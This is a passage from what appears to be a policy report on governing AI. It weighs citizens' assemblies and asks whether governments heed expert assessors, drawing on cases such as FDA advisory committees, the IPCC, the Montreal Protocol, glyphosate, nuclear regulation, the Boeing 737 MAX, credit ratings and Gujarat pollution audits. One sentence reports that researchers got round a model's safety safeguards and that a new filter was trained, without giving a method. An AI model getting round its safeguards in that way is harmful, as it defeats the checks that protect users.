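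No court would enforce the assembly's outcome. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though many signatories violate it daily. She expects a country or company that refused to take part to lose diplomatic credibility, a place in joint safety research and favourable access to chips, but the assembly would control none of these. The threat of losing access to chips is also weakest against the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips and whose cooperation matters most.

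A trusted witness would be enough only if the race is a stag hunt. If a laboratory that races while its rival slows down got 5 instead of 3, it would do better by racing even if it were certain that the rival would slow down, and only a penalty would stop it. President Trump appears to see the contest this way. Hendrix quotes him as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply that a lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. Even if they are right, leaders would have to believe this before the assembly could reassure them, and Scher's treaty faces the same obstacle.

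### Who counts as affected

Democratic theorists often hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this principle is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Releasing a model and withholding it harm different people, but organisers have to choose whom to invite before the decision is made. Goodin concluded that the principle, strictly applied, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

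A worldwide lottery for seats in an assembly can miss a small group that bears a large share of the harm. If a group makes up 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, a random assembly of 100 will contain one member of the group on average, but there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that it will contain none. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but then somebody has to choose the groups. A reasonable compromise would be for people chosen by lot to set the general level of acceptable risk, and for groups with unusual exposure, such as hospital patients, to have their own representatives when a decision concerns them.

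Someone other than the regulator needs to choose those representatives, because a regulator may prefer critics who are unlikely to challenge it. Patients' associations and trade unions could elect them, though people who belong to no organisation would have no vote. Gaikwad and colleagues offer a simple check called the standing gap, which compares the groups that a policy document names with the people who drafted it, testified about it or sat on the committee. For example, there is a clear gap if a plan mentions welfare claimants 20 times and no claimant took part.

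### Travel, money and secrets

Offering people seats does little good if they can't afford to attend. The UN Dialogue's host cities, Geneva and New York, are among the most expensive in the world. A company can send a salaried policy specialist, while a community organiser may lose wages and need a visa and childcare. Paying members for their time and covering these costs also makes a lottery fairer, since otherwise mostly people with time to spare will volunteer. Diplomats have a similar but smaller problem. At a meeting in February, they asked for hybrid sessions that officials could join from their capitals, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

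Community groups are still at a disadvantage when their travel is paid for. A large developer can commission studies, hire lawyers and answer a 200-page draft within a week, while a community group might have one part-time employee for all of its technology work. The group would need its own technical adviser and enough notice to consult them. The governing body could pay for the adviser from a levy on developers, provided the developers have no say in who is hired.

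Confidential findings are harder to share. The details of a dangerous cyber capability could help an attacker, and a citizen picked by lot won't have a security clearance. But people can decide how much risk to accept without knowing how an attack works, as long as they know what it could do, how likely it is and how sure the assessors are. In most cases, officials could give an assembly this information. Where even the existence of a capability is secret, a few representatives with security clearance could read the full assessment, though the people they represent would have to trust them without seeing it.

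### Poorer countries' claim to seats

Governments of poorer countries want seats partly because they expect to live with systems that others build. Participants at the United Nations Foundation meeting heard that only about 2% of AI research originates in Africa, and that systems trained in rich countries can perform poorly in different ecological and social conditions. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so an assembly of 100 drawn in proportion to population would have about 19 African members and about four from the United States.

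The UN gives every country an equal seat in the Dialogue, and nearly half of its scientific panel comes from developing regions. Governments told the Dialogue's organisers that including people from outside government should be "a core feature, not an add-on". They were right to treat this as a separate demand from equal seats for countries, because a ministry that buys AI to decide who gets welfare payments has different interests from the people it turns down and doesn't represent them. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by several participation groups, calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, and has sent the UN recommendations for the next Dialogue.

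### Too slow, too inexpert, too easily ignored

An assembly that meets over several weekends could not have decided what to do about Fable 5 on the afternoon of 12 June. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) addresses this problem by separating four tasks. Citizens are well suited to saying how much risk a society should bear and to judging afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits for them in advance. For instance, it might have required any emergency ban to lapse after two weeks unless the government published its evidence.

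This division also answers much of the worry about expertise, because the assembly would set the threshold and leave *p* to the technical body. But members who know little about the subject would still depend on whoever briefs them, and briefers could sway them through wording, since a model with "a 97% chance of being safe" sounds better than one with a 3% chance of being dangerous. Letting opposing experts check the briefing and letting members call their own witnesses would make this harder.

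Even some supporters of public participation have practical doubts about a global assembly. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues for local and regional engagement on AI instead. Smaller assemblies are easier to run. One in French-speaking Switzerland had 40 members and produced 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). But Swiss cantons cannot control how fast AI is developed in California. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a cheaper way to work across borders, in which a small expert group would pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. For example, a standing climate assembly might consider AI's effects on the environment.

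Token seats are a greater danger than slowness, because they can make a decision look legitimate without changing it. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related risk in North Carolina, where a public plan for the state's own AI systems might build trust before residents have any binding way to challenge what those systems do. The minimum safeguard is a duty to reply to the public's recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that governments often don't have to adopt an assembly's recommendations but may have to give reasons for rejecting them. After examining an earlier global climate assembly, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded that institutions will not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure. An AI assembly would therefore need allies in the press and parliaments, or a legal power of its own.

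Organised groups could still skew the process. A company can fund a friendly civil society group and then support its bid for a seat, so candidates should have to disclose their donors. Choosing members by lottery makes this harder, since nobody knows in advance whom to lobby, but someone still has to choose the question and fund the assembly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* observes that the ideal of randomly chosen citizens deliberating together has inspired AI companies to fund research on AI and democracy. A company that pays for an assembly could ask it how a chatbot should talk about politics without ever asking whether the next model should be built.

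## Do governments act on independent expert advice?

A government can ignore a panel of scientists as easily as it can ignore a citizens' assembly. The UN's AI panel, the EU's scientific panel and testing institutes such as CAISI and AISI leave binding decisions to others, so they do little good unless their findings change those decisions. There is little public record yet of whether their findings do. Older advisory bodies have more of a record, which researchers have measured best in American drug regulation.

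### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. In difficult cases it can consult an advisory committee. The committee consists mostly of outside physicians, researchers and statisticians, and usually includes members who represent patients, consumers or industry. At a public meeting, it discusses the trial data and normally votes on a question the FDA has written, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

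*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examines 409 meetings of the FDA's 18 human drug committees between 2010 and 2021. It compares the majority vote recorded in the official minutes with what the FDA had done a year later and by 30 November 2022. At 219 of the meetings, the committee voted on whether to approve a new drug.

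| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's action matched after one year | FDA's action matched in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes because the committee later voted again on the same drug. When Daval and colleagues added votes on new uses, safety measures and withdrawals, the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%.

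Much of the fall from 88% to 67% is due to the passage of time rather than growing defiance. A company whose drug is rejected can run another trial and apply again, while a drug that wins approval usually keeps it. For approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, long enough for new evidence to appear. However, the FDA approved 20 drugs after a negative vote without asking the committee again, so the advisers never judged any new evidence in those cases.

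Timing also explains an apparent conflict with earlier research. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 votes from 2008 to 2015, including votes on medical devices. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers. Daval's group found that in most disagreements on new drugs the FDA was more lenient. But in their one-year figures, 22 of the 30 departures were drugs that the committee had backed and the FDA had not approved, nearly the same share as in Zhang's study.

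### Why agreement does not prove influence

The agreement is much too high to be a coincidence. Of the 215 drugs in the table, the committees supported 149, and the FDA had approved 135 a year after the votes. The votes and decisions matched 86% of the time, compared with about 55% if they had been unrelated.

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for this. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may arrange the meeting to get the answer it wants. The second is easy to believe, because the committee and the FDA's reviewers look at the same trials, and a drug that clearly saves lives will impress both. The third is possible because the FDA chooses whether to hold a meeting and what to ask. For some drugs it asked whether the evidence supported approval, and for others whether approval should wait for another trial.

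Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, found that between 1997 and 2006 approval was more likely and quicker when a larger share of committee votes were in favour. The votes may have influenced the agency, but a better drug should also win more votes and be easier for the agency to approve.

The most telling cases are those in which the FDA had taken a position before hearing from its advisers. One concerns RP1, an engineered virus made by Replimune that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. The FDA rejected it in July 2025 and again in April 2026. According to *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma* (Doherty, 2026), the FDA first objected that the trial was not adequate and well controlled, largely because its patients were so varied that it was hard to separate the effect of RP1 from that of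 the drug given with it. The company reported that tumours had shrunk or disappeared in 33.6% of patients. The FDA calculated 15.7% or 24.7%, depending on how it counted patients whose tumours it thought the trial could not measure properly. On 30 July 2026 an advisory committee voted 10 to 3 that the results were clinically meaningful, and a week later the FDA approved the drug.

The vote was probably at least part of the reason for the approval. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, also gives physicians and patients some of the credit for changing the agency's mind. The FDA's leaders had also changed between the second rejection and the vote, and new leaders who call a meeting about a drug that their predecessors turned down may already be inclined to approve it.

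The FDA can also overrule an almost unanimous committee. In 2020 none of the 11 advisers voted in favour of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, but the agency approved it the following year, causing an outcry among medical and legal experts. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, suggests that the FDA uses committees partly to gain public legitimacy and avoids calling them back before a controversial reversal. If so, a negative vote mostly makes approval more embarrassing, which influences the agency less than changing its view of the science would.

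### When the agency stops asking

The 88% covers only the questions that the FDA chose to ask its committees. Committees reviewed 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 but only 6% of those approved in 2021, according to *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023). This decline happened even though federal law has required the agency since 2007 to refer new drugs with novel ingredients to a committee or summarise its reasons for not doing so. The FDA does not routinely explain what it does with the advice, and if it rejects a product, it does not respond to the committee at all.

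BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the FDA's advisory committees met only seven times that year. The FDA went against their advice after three of those meetings, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. But even if the true rate were still 16%, three or more departures in seven meetings would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The drop in meetings is better evidence that the agency had lost interest in outside advice. George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said of meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed."

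From July 2025 until 30 April 2026, the FDA held no advisory committee meeting on a specific drug. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* quotes consultants who blame factors largely unrelated to the quality of the advice: staff shortages, rapid leadership changes, new limits on members with industry ties, and a preference for quick internal reviews.

The meetings returned mainly because the FDA's leadership changed. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May, and his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, said he wanted more committees. By then the committees were short of experts. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* noted in July that the committee due to consider RP1 had only four standing members, so the agency had to recruit the rest. In the same month another panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, a goal of Health Secretary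 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported little substantive evidence that the peptides were safe or helpful. A week earlier, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest on that panel. An official who follows a vote like this one may be acting on his own views rather than on independent advice.

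On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members, including consumer representatives. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Diamantas then resigned as well, effective 4 December. His successor, Sara Brenner, is also only acting commissioner. The committees have existed since the 1960s, and two changes of leadership in about a year were enough to suspend them and then bring them back.

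### Climate reports that governments approve and then ignore

The IPCC tries to prevent this kind of neglect by involving governments in producing its reports. Scientists draft the chapters over several years and answer comments from other experts and from governments. Delegates then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that the chapters do not support. Governments also formally accept the full report, but they do not negotiate its text.

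This gives every delegation a chance to remove text it dislikes. In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that they had deleted almost 75% of his section of the summary because one delegation or another objected to nearly everything of substance. The full chapter was left unchanged, but far fewer ministers read the chapters than the summaries.

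Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which is supposed to make the text hard for them to disown. But four governments distanced themselves from the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming after approving its summary. Governments had asked for the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and they approved the summary in South Korea in October 2018. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The conference welcomed its "timely completion" instead.

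The wider record is mixed. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, two years before states agreed the UN climate convention, and its fifth came out just before the Paris Agreement. The reports almost certainly helped negotiators by giving them a shared account of the science. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2023. Emissions might have been even higher without the IPCC, but clear and repeated findings were not enough to bring them down.

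One problem is that the findings are not addressed to any particular government. Governments review progress under the Paris Agreement every five years, but each sets its own target. If scientists find that the targets together fall far short, every government can accept the finding and wait for the others to do more.

### Ozone panels that report before a scheduled decision

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But Article 6 required the parties to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. Three panels now do this work,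 one on the atmosphere, one on the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and one on technology and economics.

The parties can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds every party about six months after the parties receive notice, and no parliament needs to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which does need ratification. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000. Two years later they moved the date up to 1996 for developed countries.

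Three features of this arrangement make the panels' findings harder to ignore. The panels report before a meeting at which governments have to consider the limits, so delay is at least visible. The question is narrow, usually how soon a particular use of a particular chemical can stop. The technology panel can also often point to a substitute. Many of its members were engineers from companies that used CFCs and could report, for example, that electronics firms had found other ways to clean circuit boards.

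Substitutes lower C, the cost of a needless restriction. When C is lower, governments can act on weaker evidence, as with the 30-day halt in the draft treaty.

Scholars disagree about how much the panels contributed to the treaty's success. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the technology assessments a large role, because they showed governments what industry could achieve and helped industry achieve it. Cass Sunstein, the law professor who has proposed an American AI commission, put more weight on national interest in a 2007 comparison of the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate. He cited estimates that the ozone treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, while Kyoto would bring it $12 billion in benefits and cost $325 billion. On those figures, the American government needed little persuading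 to support the ozone treaty, and no panel could have made Kyoto attractive to it.

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to fumigate soil, helps separate the two explanations. It came under the same treaty, with the same kind of panels and a phase-out date of 2005 for developed countries. But American strawberry growers argued that the alternatives were too expensive or did not work well enough, and the parties granted exemptions for more than a decade. The panels and the timetable did not change, so the difference probably lies in the substitutes. The schedule was still useful, because growers had to apply for each exemption, a committee of experts reviewed the request, and the amounts shrank. With only one ozone treaty to study, nobody can measure how much each feature contributes.

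### Glyphosate: an assessment the Commission accepted and the public did not

The EU separates assessment from decision in food safety more firmly than the Red Book advised. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU set up in 2002 after the mad cow disease crisis, assesses risks. The European Commission and the member states decide what to do about them. Decisions on pesticides also have a deadline, because each approval expires unless the EU renews it.

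Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies considered somewhat different questions and used different evidence. The cancer agency used only published research and included studies of the products that farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies submitted by manufacturers.

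More than a million people signed a European petition for a ban. The Commission, relying on EFSA, had first proposed to renew the approval for 15 years. It then proposed ten and in 2017 settled for five, the longest period that enough governments would accept. EFSA's finding, which did not change during those two years, secured the renewal, but political resistance shortened it.

The next renewal followed a similar path. The approval was due to end in December 2022, but the assessors had not finished, so the EU extended it by a year. In July 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern, but it listed gaps in the data and could not reach firm conclusions about effects on biodiversity. The Commission proposed ten more years. Approval by the member states needed 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy, with nearly half of that population,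 abstained, so there was no such majority for or against. The law then left the decision to the Commission, which renewed the approval until December 2033.

The policy body accepted the assessment both times, so by the measure used for the FDA this is a success. But many opponents objected to things EFSA's finding could not settle, such as the effect of weedkillers on farmland wildlife or whether to trust a manufacturer's own studies. The EU responded to concerns about company studies with a 2019 law. It requires EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit, and requires companies to announce new studies before they begin, which makes bad results harder to hide. An AI security institute could face the same problem if it found that a model posed little cyber risk but the public was worried about jobs.

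### What carries over to AI

The table compares the older cases and two AI cases. Its last column shows what happens if nobody decides, which may matter as much as the quality of the advice.

| Case | Date for a decision | Question | Substitute | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | Target date for each application | Approve this drug for this use? | Varies by disease | The drug stays off the market |
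| Montreal Protocol | Assessment at least every four years | How soon can this use of this chemical end? | Usually | The existing limits stay |
| IPCC | Five-year reviews of self-chosen targets | Very broad | Increasingly, in power generation | Emissions continue |
| Glyphosate | Expiry of the approval | Renew this substance? | Disputed | The approval lapses, unless extended |
| UN AI panel | None for any limit on AI | Broad, except in briefs | Depends on the measure | Developers carry on |
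| Government tests of a frontier model | Usually the developer's release date | Can be narrow | Often for a safeguard, not for a pause | The developer can release |

Keeping the question narrow is the easiest condition to meet. CAISI's comparison of the old and new safeguards on Claude Fable 5 was about as specific as an FDA review. The UN panel's first report was much broader, but its September brief dealt with a single incident.

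Governments usually have no deadline for acting on expert advice about AI. They are supposed to agree on priorities in New York in May 2027, but no limit on AI will expire if they fail. When the EU's scientific panel sends a qualified alert, the Commission may investigate but has no deadline for deciding whether to. The developer usually sets a model's release date. The FDA's advisers also benefit from a strict default, since a company cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it. In the United States, a frontier AI developer can normally release a model unless the government blocks it, so an official who receives a worrying assessment can let the release go ahead by doing nothing.

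Substitutes exist for only some AI risks. After Amazon's researchers got round Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter within about three weeks, and its only drawback for users was some extra refusals. A preview for a few trusted customers is another easy substitute for a full release. On such questions C is small, and governments and companies will probably listen to technical bodies much as they listened to the ozone panels. The most capable model itself has no comparable substitute. If experts concluded that only a long pause would be safe, their advice would resemble the IPCC's, because whoever acted first would lose a lot and everyone would have a strong reason to wait for someone else.

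The ozone comparison is also too optimistic because the evidence on AI is less settled. Chemists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere and show that it came from CFCs. AI evaluators still disagree about whether their tests measure the right thing, so a government that dislikes a finding can more easily find an expert to dispute it.

### A record that would settle the question

The evidence on AI is so far only anecdotal. On 30 November the British prime minister announced four principles for AI, quoting a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. He had almost certainly chosen the principles before the letter arrived, so the quotation shows that he and the institute agreed, but not whether it had changed his mind. When American officials banned Fable 5, they either overruled CAISI or never asked it, and no one outside the government can tell which.

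Air pollution law offers a better model. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews its national air quality standards every five years and must consult an outside scientific committee. When it proposes a standard, it must by law state the committee's main recommendations and explain any departure from them. Daval and Kesselheim recommend clearer procedures of this kind for the FDA. They also note that, as far as they know, no one has counted how often the EPA departs from its committee's advice. Even when an agency has to explain its departures, someone still has to compile those explanations to show how often it follows the advice.

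For AI, a useful record would have an entry for every finding, including those that led to no action. The policy body would write down its provisional view before it saw the assessment. The technical body would publish its finding and state how uncertain it was, leaving out any secret details. The policy body would then state by a fixed date whether it accepted the finding, what it would do and why. The record would also need to list the cases that officials chose not to refer, because the FDA's 88% figure excludes drugs its committees never saw. Researchers could then give little weight to agreement between findings and decisions, and look at the cases in which the assessment contradicted the provisional view.

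It would take many cases to tell whether expert advice changes an agency's decisions. If an agency changed its provisional view in 10% of cases without outside advice, and in 30% of cases when its experts disagreed with it, telling those rates apart reliably would take about 60 cases of each kind. A regulator with ten such disagreements a year would need six years. The two groups of cases would also have to be similar, and they won't be if officials send their panel only the decisions for which they want political cover. A regulator could avoid that by automatically referring the most dangerous models to the panel, along with a random selection of the borderline ones.

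## Does it matter who pays and appoints the assessors?

A government that follows its experts will still decide badly if the experts slant their findings. They may slant them because their agency also promotes the industry, because the company they are judging pays them, or because a politician can dismiss them. Nuclear power, aviation, finance and pollution control offer evidence on this, including one proper experiment.

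### Promotion and safety in one agency

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and licensed those stations. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit, and the AEC's expert safety committee doubted that anyone knew enough to call it safe. According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony while his staff were still reviewing the application. The AEC refused to show the committee's report to Michigan's governor and offered it to Congress only in confidence. It then granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. A commissioner in the majority admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant such a permit before an applicant had met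 the safety requirements, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

Weighing delay against danger was the AEC's job. The worse fault was hiding the technical assessment, and in 1957 Congress made the committee's reports public, against the AEC's wishes. That didn't make the agency open about everything else. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor core, and about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had drained the model. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. At the time it was seeking the president's support for a new type of reactor, and electricity companies were pressing it for faster licences. (The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the test did not prove that real cooling systems would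 fail. The AEC did soon set new cooling requirements, which forced some plants to run at lower temperatures.)

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) spent far more on developing civilian reactors than on regulating them. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division received 3.8% of the combined budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969, and its share was still only 14% by 1974. Congress split the AEC that October. The senators insisted that the new regulator have its own safety researchers, because otherwise it would depend on the agency that was developing the reactors.

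The NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight credible, but it is hardly neutral on the question. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. When workers did the inspection, they found that acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to limit the owner's costs.

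The opposite complaint is that the split made the regulator too cautious. President Trump's May order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), notes that companies completed 133 reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says companies have started and brought into operation only two since then, and blames this partly on an "overly risk-averse culture". The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and tells it to cut staff.

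The timing only partly fits this explanation. Demand for electricity slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing became expensive, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. But regulators do have a reason to be too cautious, because they take the blame for accidents and get little credit for cheap electricity. If a regulator counts all the harm from an accident but only a tenth of what society loses from delay, the 1% threshold from the earlier example falls to about 0.1%, and the regulator will block a project with a 0.5% risk that society should accept. Splitting an agency to remove a bias towards approval can therefore make the regulator too cautious.

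The two leading AI security institutes belong to government departments that also promote industry. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which helps American companies sell abroad, and AISI is part of a British ministry that is also responsible for growth in the technology industry. Neither institute licenses anything, so the conflict of interest is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's was, but it would become serious if either gained the power to stop a release.

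### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and Boeing still paid them and decided on their promotions.

The 737 MAX had a new flight-control program, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died in two crashes. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and no rule required it to.

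The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", and found inherent conflicts of interest in the system that let Boeing employees act for the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of those employees who responded had perceived undue pressure. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Congress had removed the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation in 1996, but that was not enough to prevent this deference to Boeing.

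The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report. A group of aviation specialists working for the transportation secretary was less critical, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. The safety record partly supports their conclusion. Delegation is decades old, and in the nine years before the first MAX crash only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline. Congress also kept the system, but in late 2020 it required the FAA itself to approve the employees who do the delegated work and created penalties for managers who interfere with them.

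Delegation works best on familiar parts, where the regulator knows how to judge the results. It failed on MCAS, a new system that the FAA did not fully understand. An AI regulator could reasonably let a developer's staff run routine tests, but a frontier model has many more new and poorly understood features than an updated airliner, so much less of the work would be safe to delegate.

### Credit ratings and the paying customer

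Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Until the 1970s investors paid for the ratings, and then the agencies began to charge the borrowers. Moody's switched four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which lets researchers compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P switched in 1974, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

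The rating agencies' most expensive failure was in rating mortgage securities. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis called the agencies key enablers of the meltdown, and reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Some of this was honest error, since few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country at once. The agencies blamed the complexity of the products.

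That defence is harder to make for ordinary company loans. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examines loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls by a certain amount. Under Disney's 2005 loan, a cut from A+ to A would have cost nothing, but a further cut to A− would have added as much as about $225,000 a year in interest. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, or about a quarter of the average rate, though this cost would not affect agencies that cared only about accuracy. The effect was stronger for an agency's most profitable clients. It also appeared within the same loan over time, so it does not merely reflect healthier companies choosing such loans. Moody's and S&P later paid large settlements to the US government over their mortgage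 ratings and renewed their promises of impartiality, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the bias weakened.

Selling other services to the companies being rated has a similar effect. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, found that Indian companies that bought other services from a rating agency got higher ratings from it but defaulted more often. They could do the study only because India required agencies to disclose what clients paid them. An AI evaluator that also sold safety advice to developers would face the same temptation to assess its clients too favourably.

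However, having users pay does not fully solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) examined an agency that investors pay and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so these customers also wanted generous ratings. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends payment by borrowers and points out that even in the crisis, securities with better ratings defaulted less often. This supports the ranking, but a buyer who relied on a top rating still lost money if the whole scale was too generous. For AI, the benefits attached to a pass matter as well as who pays for the assessment. A certificate that shielded a model's customers from lawsuits would give them, too, a reason to want an easy test.

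### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, which studies of ratings cannot do with agencies and their clients. Since 1996, Gujarat's factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the system already had safeguards. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could remove those who cheated, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

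These rules did not work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of readings for soot and dust from boilers were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, which suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

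The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangements in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

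Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per factory.

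The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this evidence doesn't come from the random comparison. The changes probably also depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could easily take a higher fee and do no better work, and even with checks, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Two years may also be too short to show whether the checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

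### What a body for AI could copy

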